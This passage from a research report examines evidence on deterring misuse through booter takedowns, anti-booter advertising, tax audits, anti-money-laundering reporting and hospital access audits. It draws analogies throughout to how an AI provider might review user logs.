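The severity of a sentence does not explain the pattern. In April 2017, a British court sentenced a booter operator to 24 months in custody, but none of the five falls followed that sentence. The largest fall came after a sentence of six months' home confinement, community service and $8.6 million in restitution, though other events were also disrupting the market around then. Collier and colleagues conclude that news of court cases has no consistent effect.

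The researchers looked for falls in attacks first and for causes afterwards, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Some events also overlap, as the 13 weeks after Hack Forums closed its booter section include an international police operation in December 2016 that arrested 34 people for using booters. The differences between countries are more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, with no significant change in Russia. Attacks rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the takedown, and the researchers attribute this rise to revenge.

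Attacks may fall after a takedown simply because customers can't order them from a website that no longer exists, rather than because anyone was deterred. Websites can also return quickly. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that one of the services the FBI seized in December 2018 was attracting substantial traffic at a new address three days later. Someone had registered the address in June and left it unused until the seizure.

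The 2022 operation was much larger. The FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters it could reach, about half of those operating. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. Of the 48, 25 came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still recovered within about six weeks, so customers had probably found other services or methods. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may have achieved less than the table suggests.

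Vu and colleagues also read posts on Hack Forums and found that people there were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and less likely to describe booters as legal. These posts are few, and the people who wrote them may not be typical customers. At least some people saw the risk as higher than before, yet total attacks still recovered.

### Warnings before the act

From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaling both counts to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American trend a slope of 5.3. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on British targets stopped growing. Growth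 resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements worked by classical deterrence, in which people respond to a higher risk of being caught. They think the advertisements kept new users out by undermining a widespread belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who learns that an act is a crime also learns that the police might come.

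Later campaigns did not reproduce the result. Moneva and Leukfeldt studied seven of them in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022, and compared attacks on those countries with attacks on similar countries that had no advertisements. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the two Dutch campaigns they could assess separately. The other five changes were not statistically significant. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that British police were visiting potential offenders at home during the original campaign, so the visits, or the visits and advertisements together, may have produced the original result. The British finding may also never have been robust.

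Their method could have missed a modest effect. The decoys record the victim's location, not the attacker's, and in one booter's records only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. An advertisement shown only in the Netherlands could not have influenced the other attacks.

NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, describes an experiment in which deterrent messages halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. The messages had a much larger effect than the banners had on hackers, perhaps because the visitors had not yet done anything and could easily turn back. But people determined to find illegal material may respond less, and counting visits to one website misses anyone who went to another.

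### Why some falls lasted longer

None of the falls in the table lasted much longer than three months. The two longest followed actions that affected many booters at once. Hack Forums closed the section where customers found and compared booters, and the FBI's operation in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters. After the takedown of a single booter, Webstresser, the market recovered in a few weeks.

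Small obstacles can also put off customers who aren't very committed. Collier and colleagues cite a study of PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters, which found that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The change of payment method was enough for vDOS to lose the rest, though they may have gone elsewhere.

Repeated takedowns may achieve less than the first. All 11 booters taken down in May 2023 returned, and nine of them had already come back from the first seizure. Their operators had become quicker at setting up new addresses. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators.

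Effects also tend to fade when an intervention ends. The British advertisements seem to have worked for little longer than they ran, and a police patrol can't deter anyone after it leaves. An AI provider has an advantage because it can monitor its users all the time. But if only one provider does so, it is in the same position as the police when they closed only Webstresser.

### From teenagers to professionals

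Booter customers are unusually easy to frighten. Police believe most of them are minors, and some use booters to disrupt school exams or to knock opponents out of online games. Few take even basic precautions. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address. By contrast, over 60% of transactions came through anonymous connections in a study they cite of a service for disguising the origin of cryptocurrency. Professional criminals also already know that what they do is illegal, so they learn nothing new from an advertisement explaining the law.

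Police action has had mixed results in more professional markets. Collier and colleagues describe research on online drug markets, where a large international operation reduced the number of dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on trade. In another study, the drug markets' revenue appeared to rise after news of heavy sentences. The ransomware group LockBit, which extorts money by locking victims' files, reappeared a week after an international operation against it.

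The findings on booter customers therefore probably apply best to casual misusers of AI who use an account in their own name and may not realise they are breaking the law. The findings are much weaker evidence about criminals who use stolen accounts.

The people who ran booters had more experience than their customers. Of the 48 services seized in 2022, 23 never returned. One operator called his income "risky and unsustainable" and wrote that he expected more police action. But most booters earn very little, so many operators had little reason to stay. The two largest services, with more than half of the attacks that booters reported, kept operating through both waves.

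## What do tax audits show about the risk of detection?

Researchers who studied booters could count attacks, but they had to guess from the timing whether fear of arrest had deterred anyone. Tax authorities can run a cleaner test by picking people at random, auditing them thoroughly to measure how much they hide, and then raising the risk of an audit for some of them. Becker's theory should also suit tax evasion better than most crimes, since both the gain and the penalty are sums of money.

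### The gain from hiding a dollar

The standard model comes from the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, who in 1972 applied Becker's theory to a taxpayer deciding how much income to report. In its simplest form, she is risk-neutral and hides enough income to save $1 in tax. With probability p the authority finds out, and she must pay the dollar plus a penalty. Her average gain is

1 − p × (1 + penalty rate)

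If authorities catch 1% of evaders and the penalty is 75% of the tax evaded, a taxpayer gains on average 1 − 0.01 × 1.75, or about 98 cents, for every dollar she evades. Evasion loses money on average only when the chance of detection exceeds 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 57%, and no tax authority audits close to that share of taxpayers.

The model therefore predicts that most people will cheat a great deal, but most people don't. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, projects that Americans paid about 85% of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Some economists concluded that guilt, patriotism or social norms must keep people honest.

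In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) offer a simpler explanation: the audit rate is a poor guide to the chance of being caught. Employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority directly what they paid each person. This third-party reporting lets a computer compare their figures with the tax return. Someone who leaves out part of her wages will probably be found out even if no auditor looks at her return.

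In an invented example, a woman earns wages from an employer and some cash from tutoring. She pays 30% tax on both, and her chance of an audit is 1%.

| | Hides $1,000 of wages | Hides $1,000 of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved if nobody notices | $300 | $300 |
| Chance of detection | 99% | 1% |
| Average gain with a 75% penalty | −$220 | $295 |
| Average gain with no penalty | $3 | $297 |

Hiding the wages is almost pointless even without a penalty, because the authority collects the missing tax. A fraudster similarly gains little if his AI provider cuts him off before the victim pays.

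Kleven and colleagues build this into the model by letting the chance of detection rise as a person hides more. She stops adding to the hidden amount when

p × (1 + penalty rate) × (1 + ε) = 1

where ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1%. With a 1% chance of detection and a 75% penalty, ε would have to be about 56. That is a plausible value for someone who has already hidden all her cash and is thinking about her wages, since hiding even a little of them raises the chance of detection from almost nothing to almost 100%. So the extended model predicts widespread cheating on cash and hardly any on wages.

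### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues tested this prediction with the Danish tax authority on about 42,800 people, of whom 17,764 were self-employed. In 2007 the authority audited a random half of the group without warning and checked every item on their returns. It did not tell them they were part of a study. It did not audit the other half, even if their returns looked suspicious. The audits took up 21% of the authority's auditing resources that year.

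| | Income that third parties reported | Income that only the taxpayer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Share of net income | 95% | 5% |
| Share of detected evasion | 13% | 87% |
| Evasion as a share of net income | 0.3% | 37% |
| Evasion as a share of income before deductions and losses | 0.2% | 16% |

These figures are from the 2010 working paper. The abstract of the published version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), gives no percentages but describes the first rate as close to zero and the second as substantial. The 37% may overstate the problem, because self-reported income and deductions nearly cancel out, leaving a small total to divide by. The 16% avoids this. But all the rates are minimums, because even a thorough auditor misses some hidden income, and probably misses more of it where there is no paper trail.

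The audit data give some reason to doubt that people with self-reported income are simply less honest. Self-employed people hid about 12% of the business income that only they reported, but only 0.9% of the business income that someone else also reported. Social and economic characteristics such as sex, marital status and industry explained about 2% of the variation in who had misreported, while the amount and type of self-reported income, together with the tax authority's warning flags, explained about 17%.

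Still, nobody assigned third-party reporting at random. Danes also receive a tax return with the third parties' figures already filled in, so a person who does nothing still reports that income. Some of the compliance may therefore come from inaction rather than fear of detection.

In a later stage of the experiment, in the spring of 2008, the authority sent one third of the employees a letter warning that it would certainly audit their next return. Another third got a letter saying it would audit half of the people in their group, and the rest got no letter. The letters arrived about a month before the filing deadline, so people could still correct their returns.

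Among those without a letter, 13.4% changed the net income on the pre-filled return. A letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the extra changes increased the tax owed. Threatening a certain audit had about twice the effect of threatening a 50% chance of one. This fits the Allingham and Sandmo model, although the effect is small for such a large change in risk. Employees had little self-reported income to correct, and someone who expects an audit may still expect the auditor to miss cash income.

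The experiment suggests that independent records, checked by computer every time, keep people honest far more effectively than occasional audits. Kleven and colleagues conclude that tax authorities should spend money on third-party reporting before traditional audits of self-reported items.

### How much people hide when nobody else reports

The pattern is similar in the United States, where people have mostly had to fill in their own returns. The IRS classifies income by its "visibility", meaning how much of it third parties report and whether they also withhold the tax, as employers do when they deduct it from wages. The table gives the share of each type of income that people misreported in 2014–2016.

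| Visibility of the income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with withholding | 1% |
| Substantial reporting, no withholding | 6% |
| Little or no reporting, such as income from a small business | 55% |

Withholding prevents evasion because the worker never receives the money owed in tax, while third-party reporting only makes evasion detectable. The middle row, where the authority can see the income but has not yet taken the tax, already shows most of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The comparison is rough, since shopkeepers differ from office workers in other ways, but detection alone seems to remove most of the evasion. It works because detection is nearly certain and the authority can collect the unpaid tax it finds.

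The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the latest official estimate, puts the tax gap at $696 billion. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by CRFB, a budget research group in Washington, gives $606 billion as the amount left after late payments and enforcement. Of the $381 billion that individuals avoided by underreporting, it attributes $179 billion (47%) to income with little or no third-party reporting.

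The 2022 figures are projections from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so they would not reflect any recent change in behaviour. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* says an update for 2023 was due in the autumn of 2025. Bell (2026) reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the update was still late in September 2026.

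Recent staff cuts at the IRS are an unplanned test of whether audits deter tax evasion. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Yet taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion that year, 13.2% more than two years earlier, though Cohn (2026) notes in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* that this comparison ignores inflation. The increase doesn't show that audits deter no one, because prices and incomes rose, employers kept withholding tax regardless of audits, and we can't observe what taxpayers would have paid if the IRS had kept its auditors.

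The tax gap also includes honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the federal loss from deliberate cheating alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The high estimate is more than two and a half times the low one, even though the IRS knows most taxpayers by name and can audit any of them.

### Do people respond to the stated odds?

The Danish letters worked roughly as the theory predicts, but letters in a Uruguayan experiment did not. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) worked with the country's tax authority to send letters to the owners of 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. These firms pay value-added tax, and the authority could check their paper invoices only by auditing the firms. The average firm paid about $11,800 in tax a year.

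Every firm in the main experiment received a letter, so the researchers could separate the effect of its content from the effect of being contacted by the tax office. Some letters contained only general information. Others also gave the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty, and firms that received these paid about 6.3% more tax over the following year. A paragraph explaining that evasion makes an audit more likely raised payments by 7.4%. A paragraph about the public services that the missing tax could fund raised them by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant.

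The researchers then tested whether the numbers in the letter affected how much owners paid. They calculated the statistics for each letter from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so one owner might read that the chance of an audit was 8% and another that it was 15%, and both figures were truthful. Owners who saw a higher probability or a higher penalty paid no more than the others. In a separate group that the authority had selected for possible audits, threatening a 50% chance of an audit had no more effect than threatening a 25% chance.

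A follow-up survey found that the letter with the statistics had lowered owners' estimates of the risk of an audit. In the Allingham and Sandmo model, this should have encouraged them to cheat more, but they paid more tax. Bérgolo and colleagues think that the mention of an audit frightened people, and that frightened people give little thought to probabilities. If so, audits could deter evasion without catching anyone.

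It is unclear why Danish employees responded differently to a 50% and a 100% chance of being audited, while Uruguayan firms responded the same way to 25% and 50%. A guaranteed audit may be a special case because nobody can hope to avoid it. The studies also measured different outcomes, the number of employees who corrected their returns in Denmark and the amount firms paid in Uruguay.

Both results suggest that a well-timed warning can change behaviour, but they differ on whether the number in it matters. This is relevant to an AI provider considering whether to announce how many sessions it reviews. In the inspection game, a credible promise to review 11% of sessions deters a user who behaves only if the risk is at least 10%. If users are like the Uruguayan owners, few will make that calculation, and a plain reminder that someone may read the log could work just as well. But these owners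 received one certified letter from an authority they already feared. A chatbot user who sees the same notice every day, and never hears of anyone getting into trouble, might stop noticing it.

### What people do after an audit

People may also learn about the risk of detection from being audited. In Denmark, reported net income rose by 2,554 kroner more among people audited in 2007 than among those who weren't audited (about $490 at the exchange rate Kleven and colleagues use). That difference was 45% of the amount the audits had uncovered. Self-reported income accounted for 91% of the increase. Income reported by third parties, where people already expected the tax authority to notice misreporting, did not change significantly.

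Earlier American studies had found no clear effect of audits. One followed people who knew they had been picked at random, so the audit gave them no reason to think the IRS suspected them. Another looked at ordinary audits, where it is hard to separate the effect of the audit from the effect of the habits that prompted it.

An audit could also make people less honest, because someone whose auditor overlooks unreported cash learns that it is safe to hide. Kleven and colleagues point out that Danish taxpayers typically heard about an audit only when the inspector suspected a problem, so most of those who knew about theirs had seen that audits can detect problems. An AI provider that questioned many users and then accepted false explanations could instead teach them that they can get away with misuse.

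More recent American evidence suggests that audits have a large, lasting effect on the tax people pay. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Using randomly selected audits, they find that the change in a person's behaviour after an audit brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself, so most of the money arrives later. This multiple is similar for rich and poor. Auditing high earners therefore brings in more mainly because the audits themselves recover more per dollar spent.

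This is specific deterrence, the effect of enforcement on the person who experienced it. It leaves out people who pay honestly because they have heard about audits, so it may understate the value of auditing. It also depends on the audited person still filing returns the following year. A provider that bans a user loses the chance to see him behave better, and if he returns under another name, the provider can't tell whether the ban changed his behavior.

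### What random audits miss

Audits can miss evasion by people who are skilled at hiding money. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017), Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman used customer records leaked from HSBC's Swiss private bank and from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. They matched the names to wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Scandinavians evaded about 3% of their personal taxes on average, but the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 30%. Random audits had failed to capture this higher rate among the richest.

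The Danish experiment could easily have missed these people, because any random sample includes few of them and foreign banks that promise secrecy don't send their records to the tax authority. The low overall evasion rate that Kleven and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about ordinary taxpayers but weak evidence about the very rich.

Alstadsæter and colleagues also studied evaders who came forward under tax amnesties, and found that they did not replace evasion with more legal tax avoidance. But these people had chosen to confess, and those who stayed hidden may be different.

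Threats of an audit may also work less well on the highest earners. Kleven and colleagues describe a small experiment in Minnesota in which about 1,700 taxpayers received letters warning of a higher risk of audit. The letters seemed to make the highest earners report less income. The effect was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Or accountants, who can treat an audit as a negotiation, may have advised them to report a low income as an opening offer.

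American officials have long adjusted their estimates for what auditors miss. For the 1992 tax-gap figures, they multiplied some of the evasion auditors found by 3.28. That multiplier came from a 1976 survey of taxpayers, and Kleven and colleagues consider it very imprecise. More recent estimates are also incomplete. According to CRFB's *Primer*, a former head of the IRS thought in 2021 that the true gap might reach $1 trillion a year if it included sources such as cryptocurrency trading and foreign income.

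### From tax returns to AI logs

An AI provider's log is a little like a third-party report, because the user can't edit it and software can read all of it. But an employer's report contains the fact that a taxpayer might lie about. If she reports $50,000 in wages and her employer reports $60,000, one of them is wrong. A log records what the user typed and what the model answered, but not whether the network he asked about was his own, so the provider can't use the log to check his claim that it was.

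To benefit from matching, the provider would need a second record from someone else. For example, companies could register the security firms they allow to attack their networks, and software could check each request against the register before or after the AI system answers it. Complaints from fraud victims could later serve the same purpose. Without such a record, the provider is like a tax authority looking for cash income. Even in Denmark, where people are generally honest about their wages, a good deal of cash income goes unreported.

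Tax authorities also know who the taxpayer is and can collect the unpaid tax plus a penalty, advantages that providers mostly lack. In the formula at the start of this section, a caught evader loses $1.75 for every dollar she tried to keep. The fraudster with the $20 account loses one cent for every dollar he makes, so even perfect matching would not deter him.

The tax year also helps, because the authority knows when people will decide what to report. It can warn them just beforehand and check again 12 months later. Unpaid tax is still owed when an auditor finds it three years later, whereas discovering a theft from a computer network late does not undo the loss. Among AI users, an employee with a company account is probably most like a taxpayer, because her employer knows her name, pays her salary and expects her back the next day.

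The random audit may be the most useful thing to copy, because it would help a provider estimate how much misuse it misses. The provider could have people closely review randomly chosen sessions, whether or not its software had flagged them. If reviewers found 20 cases of misuse in 10,000 sessions and the software had flagged five of those cases, the provider could roughly estimate that its software catches a quarter of the misuse that a careful reader can recognise.

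Such a review would still miss the equivalent of the offshore account, such as work that a group splits among many accounts so that each session looks harmless. It would also provide little information about rare misuse. If one session in a million involves work on a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 sessions has about a 99% chance of including no such session.

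## Does monitoring known customers and employees work in banks and hospitals?

Banks and hospitals record what known people do every day and search the records for signs of wrongdoing. This is closer to how an AI provider reviews its logs than tax enforcement is, because a tax authority sees most people's affairs once a year. Banks look for money laundering, which means moving criminal money so that it seems to come from a legal source. Hospitals look for employees who open patients' records without a medical reason.

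### How a bank watches its customers

Suppose a man opens an account for his restaurant. The bank checks who he is and estimates how much cash a restaurant of that size should take in. Software compares his transactions with that profile. If he starts depositing $9,500 in cash every other day, the software raises an alert, and an employee looks at the account and may ask him where the money came from. If his answer doesn't convince her, the bank sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, usually within 30 days. Police and tax investigators can then find his name in FinCEN's database. The law forbids the bank from telling him about the report.

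US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits to stay under the limit. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that the United States introduced suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1996 to deal with such tricks. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't work out which transactions will go unreported.

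These duties developed piecemeal. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) describes how Italy began requiring banks to report large cash deposits because of concern in the late 1970s that bank robberies were funding the Red Brigades, a militant group. The United States and Britain later made it a crime to launder drug money, and in 1989 a group of governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards and evaluates countries against them. The standards require banks to identify their customers. The rest of the system depends on these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, since a report about an account is of little use if nobody knows whose it is. Governments later extended the duties to accountants, lawyers, estate agents and car dealers.

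### What the reports lead to

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The review doesn't give the share of SARs that led to action. About 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes covering areas such as financial crime, terrorism and drug trafficking, although other agencies use the reports too. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to a bank filing, and courts convicted 2,795.

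The filings seem to be more useful for building a case against someone already under suspicion than for discovering new suspects. At the criminal investigation branch of the IRS, 88.6% of the cases opened that year had a main suspect who appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% of cases began with a filing.

Sometimes the system stops the harm itself. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen money before the thieves can withdraw it. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the programme. Its partners froze half of this and returned $95.5 million to victims. But this depends on a victim noticing the theft quickly, so it doesn't help with crimes like drug sales, where the buyer won't report the payment.

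Filing more suspicious transaction reports doesn't seem to produce more convictions for money laundering. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) studied the European Union, where reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports also had more laundering convictions, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries and a common trend over time. The study counts only laundering convictions, so it would miss cases where a report helped convict someone of another crime, such as drug dealing.

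### Does bank monitoring deter crime?

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the worldwide system has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. The underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion criminals make each year, and that businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated, and nobody has a credible estimate of how much criminals earn.

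Figures for recovered money, even if accurate, would not measure deterrence because they leave out the crimes that nobody attempted. An AI provider's ban counts have the same limitation. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, reports a similar objection to a later review by the criminologists Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter. Some participants argued that nobody can make a sweeping judgment about the system without knowing what the world would be like without it. FATF's vice-president also disputed the review's conclusions and called the system a work in progress.

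This is a good reason not to rely on Pol's percentage, but it isn't evidence that the system deters anyone. Deterrence might show up in the price of laundering, which should rise if the work becomes riskier. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering has become harder, more expensive or less common. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum. At 10%, a dealer with $100,000 keeps $90,000, so in Becker's terms the system has reduced his gain without making the crime unprofitable.

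Many criminals don't need a launderer. Sharman notes that drug dealers can spend their cash on new stock and everyday expenses. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) uses a mathematical model to link the deterrent effect of laundering controls to how useful dirty money is without laundering. A dealer who can live on cash has little reason to worry about being detected by his bank.

*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, estimates the effect of a FATF evaluation by comparing countries evaluated at different times. Authorities detected 37% more laundering cases after an evaluation, but fraud and drug and human trafficking did not measurably change, possibly because the risk of being caught was very low to begin with. If a launderer's chance of being caught is 1%, a 37% increase raises it to only 1.37%. Trafficking is also hard to measure, so the study could have missed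 a small effect.

There is better evidence that criminals avoid banks that monitor them. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Williams, Slutzky and Villamizar-Villegas) found that bank deposits fell in Colombian municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking after the country tightened its money laundering rules. The fall became noticeable only about 18 months later, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases, so criminals may have been reacting to enforcement rather than to the new rules.

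The money may have gone elsewhere. *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* (2024) found that after Caribbean tax havens became stricter, business activity grew in US counties with financial links to them, especially among small firms and in areas with heavy drug trafficking. It interprets this growth as the creation of front companies, which mix criminal money with their sales. According to *Money laundering*, a summary from the Swiss university USI, the shift could have added $14 billion to the value of US businesses. In both countries, monitoring seems to have kept some criminal money out of the watched banks, but neither result shows that monitoring reduced the crimes that produced the money.

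### The "crying wolf" problem

A US bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts modelled how this affects reporting. In his model, a bank pays to check each transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to report it. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report, not how strongly the bank suspected laundering.

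Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its checks are right 90% of the time, so they flag 90 of the criminal transfers and 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. Checking a transfer costs $1 and filing a report costs $50. If the bank doesn't report a criminal transfer, the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering it and fining the bank.

Checking every transfer and reporting the 1,080 flagged ones costs the bank $64,000. This avoids nine fines on average, one for every ten criminal transfers reported, so it is worthwhile if a fine is above about $7,100. Reporting the other 8,920 transfers as well would cost another $446,000 and avoid one more fine, so it is worthwhile only if a fine is above $446,000.

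| Fine per missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $7,100 | Checks nothing | 0 | – |
| $7,100 to $446,000 | Reports flagged transfers | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| Far above $446,000 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row the reports tell the police nothing, because one transfer in 100 was laundering before the bank checked any of them. In general, the highest fine that doesn't cause over-reporting is

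(α + δ − 2αδ) × c ÷ (α × (1 − δ) × I)

where α is the share of transfers that are laundering, δ is how often the checks are right, c is the cost of a report, and I is the chance that the authorities discover an unreported case.

If laundering becomes more harmful, the authorities should investigate it harder, which raises I. Doubling I to 20% in the example halves the highest safe fine to $223,000. Takáts therefore argues that fines for missed reports should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, and that the United States was wrong to raise them after the attacks of September 2001. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. With I at its original 10%, a $50 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise the highest safe fine to $892,000. If software instead cuts the cost of a report to $5, any fine above $44,600 gives the bank a reason to report everything.

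American data fit the model. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. According to Jensen and colleagues, bank staff speak of "defensive reports", which suggests that the incentive is real.

European evidence is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reporting rose and its quality fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. According to Jensen and colleagues, Unger and van Waarden explain the difference by the more cooperative legal tradition in which Dutch regulators and banks work. In Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that not all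 of the extra reports were low-quality. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information, at least when inspectors look at how banks work instead of waiting to fine them for a missed case.

AI companies could face the same problem if a law penalised them for every dangerous user they failed to report to the police. They would lose little by reporting a harmless user, and they could automate the reports.

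### When the bank isn't deterred

Some banks hardly monitor their customers. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money. According to the US Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, and three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. FinCEN says it fined three businesses, including TD Bank, a total of more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

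Becker's condition applies to banks as well as their customers. Suppose a bank could save $1.2 billion over several years by neglecting its monitoring, with a 50% chance of a $2 billion fine. The expected fine is $1 billion, so neglect is profitable. Launderers can also be profitable customers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), a summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review, says regulators have fined virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe for laundering violations. Large fines did not lower share prices and may even have raised them.

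Some firms offend again after paying a penalty. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, the agency's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The firm had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case.

An AI provider has a weaker version of this conflict of interest, since a banned user stops paying. If nobody checks whether the provider reads its logs, a user's chance of being caught depends on how much the provider chooses to spend on reading them.

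### The United States is loosening the rules

In April 2026, the US regulator FinCEN proposed that banks spend less effort on low-risk customers and concentrate on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect every illicit transaction. Under this and related proposals, regulators would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical mistakes. That could reduce defensive reporting, but K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the proposal doesn't change the requirements for suspicious activity reports and cash reports.

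In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from having to tell the government who owns them, a duty it had suspended in March 2025. Banks still have to ask business customers who owns them, but in November FinCEN proposed that they no longer repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) gives FinCEN's estimate that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year. The proposal would save work, but a bank that relies on an old check could miss a change of owner.

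### Why hospitals let staff look first

An emergency doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient she has never met. If she had to wait for permission, the patient could die. Hospitals therefore often let staff open almost any record and audit access afterwards. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* describes a hospital where about 2,900 of 3,511 employees had access to the electronic records.

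Hospitals can audit access to files more easily than banks can because they have a second record to check against. Software can compare the log of who opened a patient's file with the list of staff treating that patient. If a maternity nurse opens the file of a neighbour who is in hospital with a broken hip, the nurse will be in the log but not on the list.

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested what happens when a hospital tells employees it has noticed them opening patient records without permission. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 such employees. About half, chosen at random, received an email that night saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related reason, and that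 this was a privacy violation. The others received no email. To keep the comparison fair, the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Later violations | 4 | 326 |
| Later violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The warning email reduced the share of repeat offenders by 95%, a much larger effect than any of the letters about tax audits had. The email didn't threaten a specific punishment. Both groups faced the same monitoring, but only the warned employees knew they had been caught. In the other group, 40% offended again, so monitoring that they didn't notice did little to stop them.

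It is less clear why the email worked. Nearly all the later violations involved the same patient as the first one, so the trial mainly shows that a warning stops people from returning to a record that interests them. Some employees may have been checking on a sick relative or friend without knowing that the hospital required written authorisation even for a family member's record. They may have stopped because they had learned the rule, like the booter customers who hadn't known that they were breaking the law. Others may have feared for their jobs. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure how many employees never looked at a record because they knew about the monitoring.

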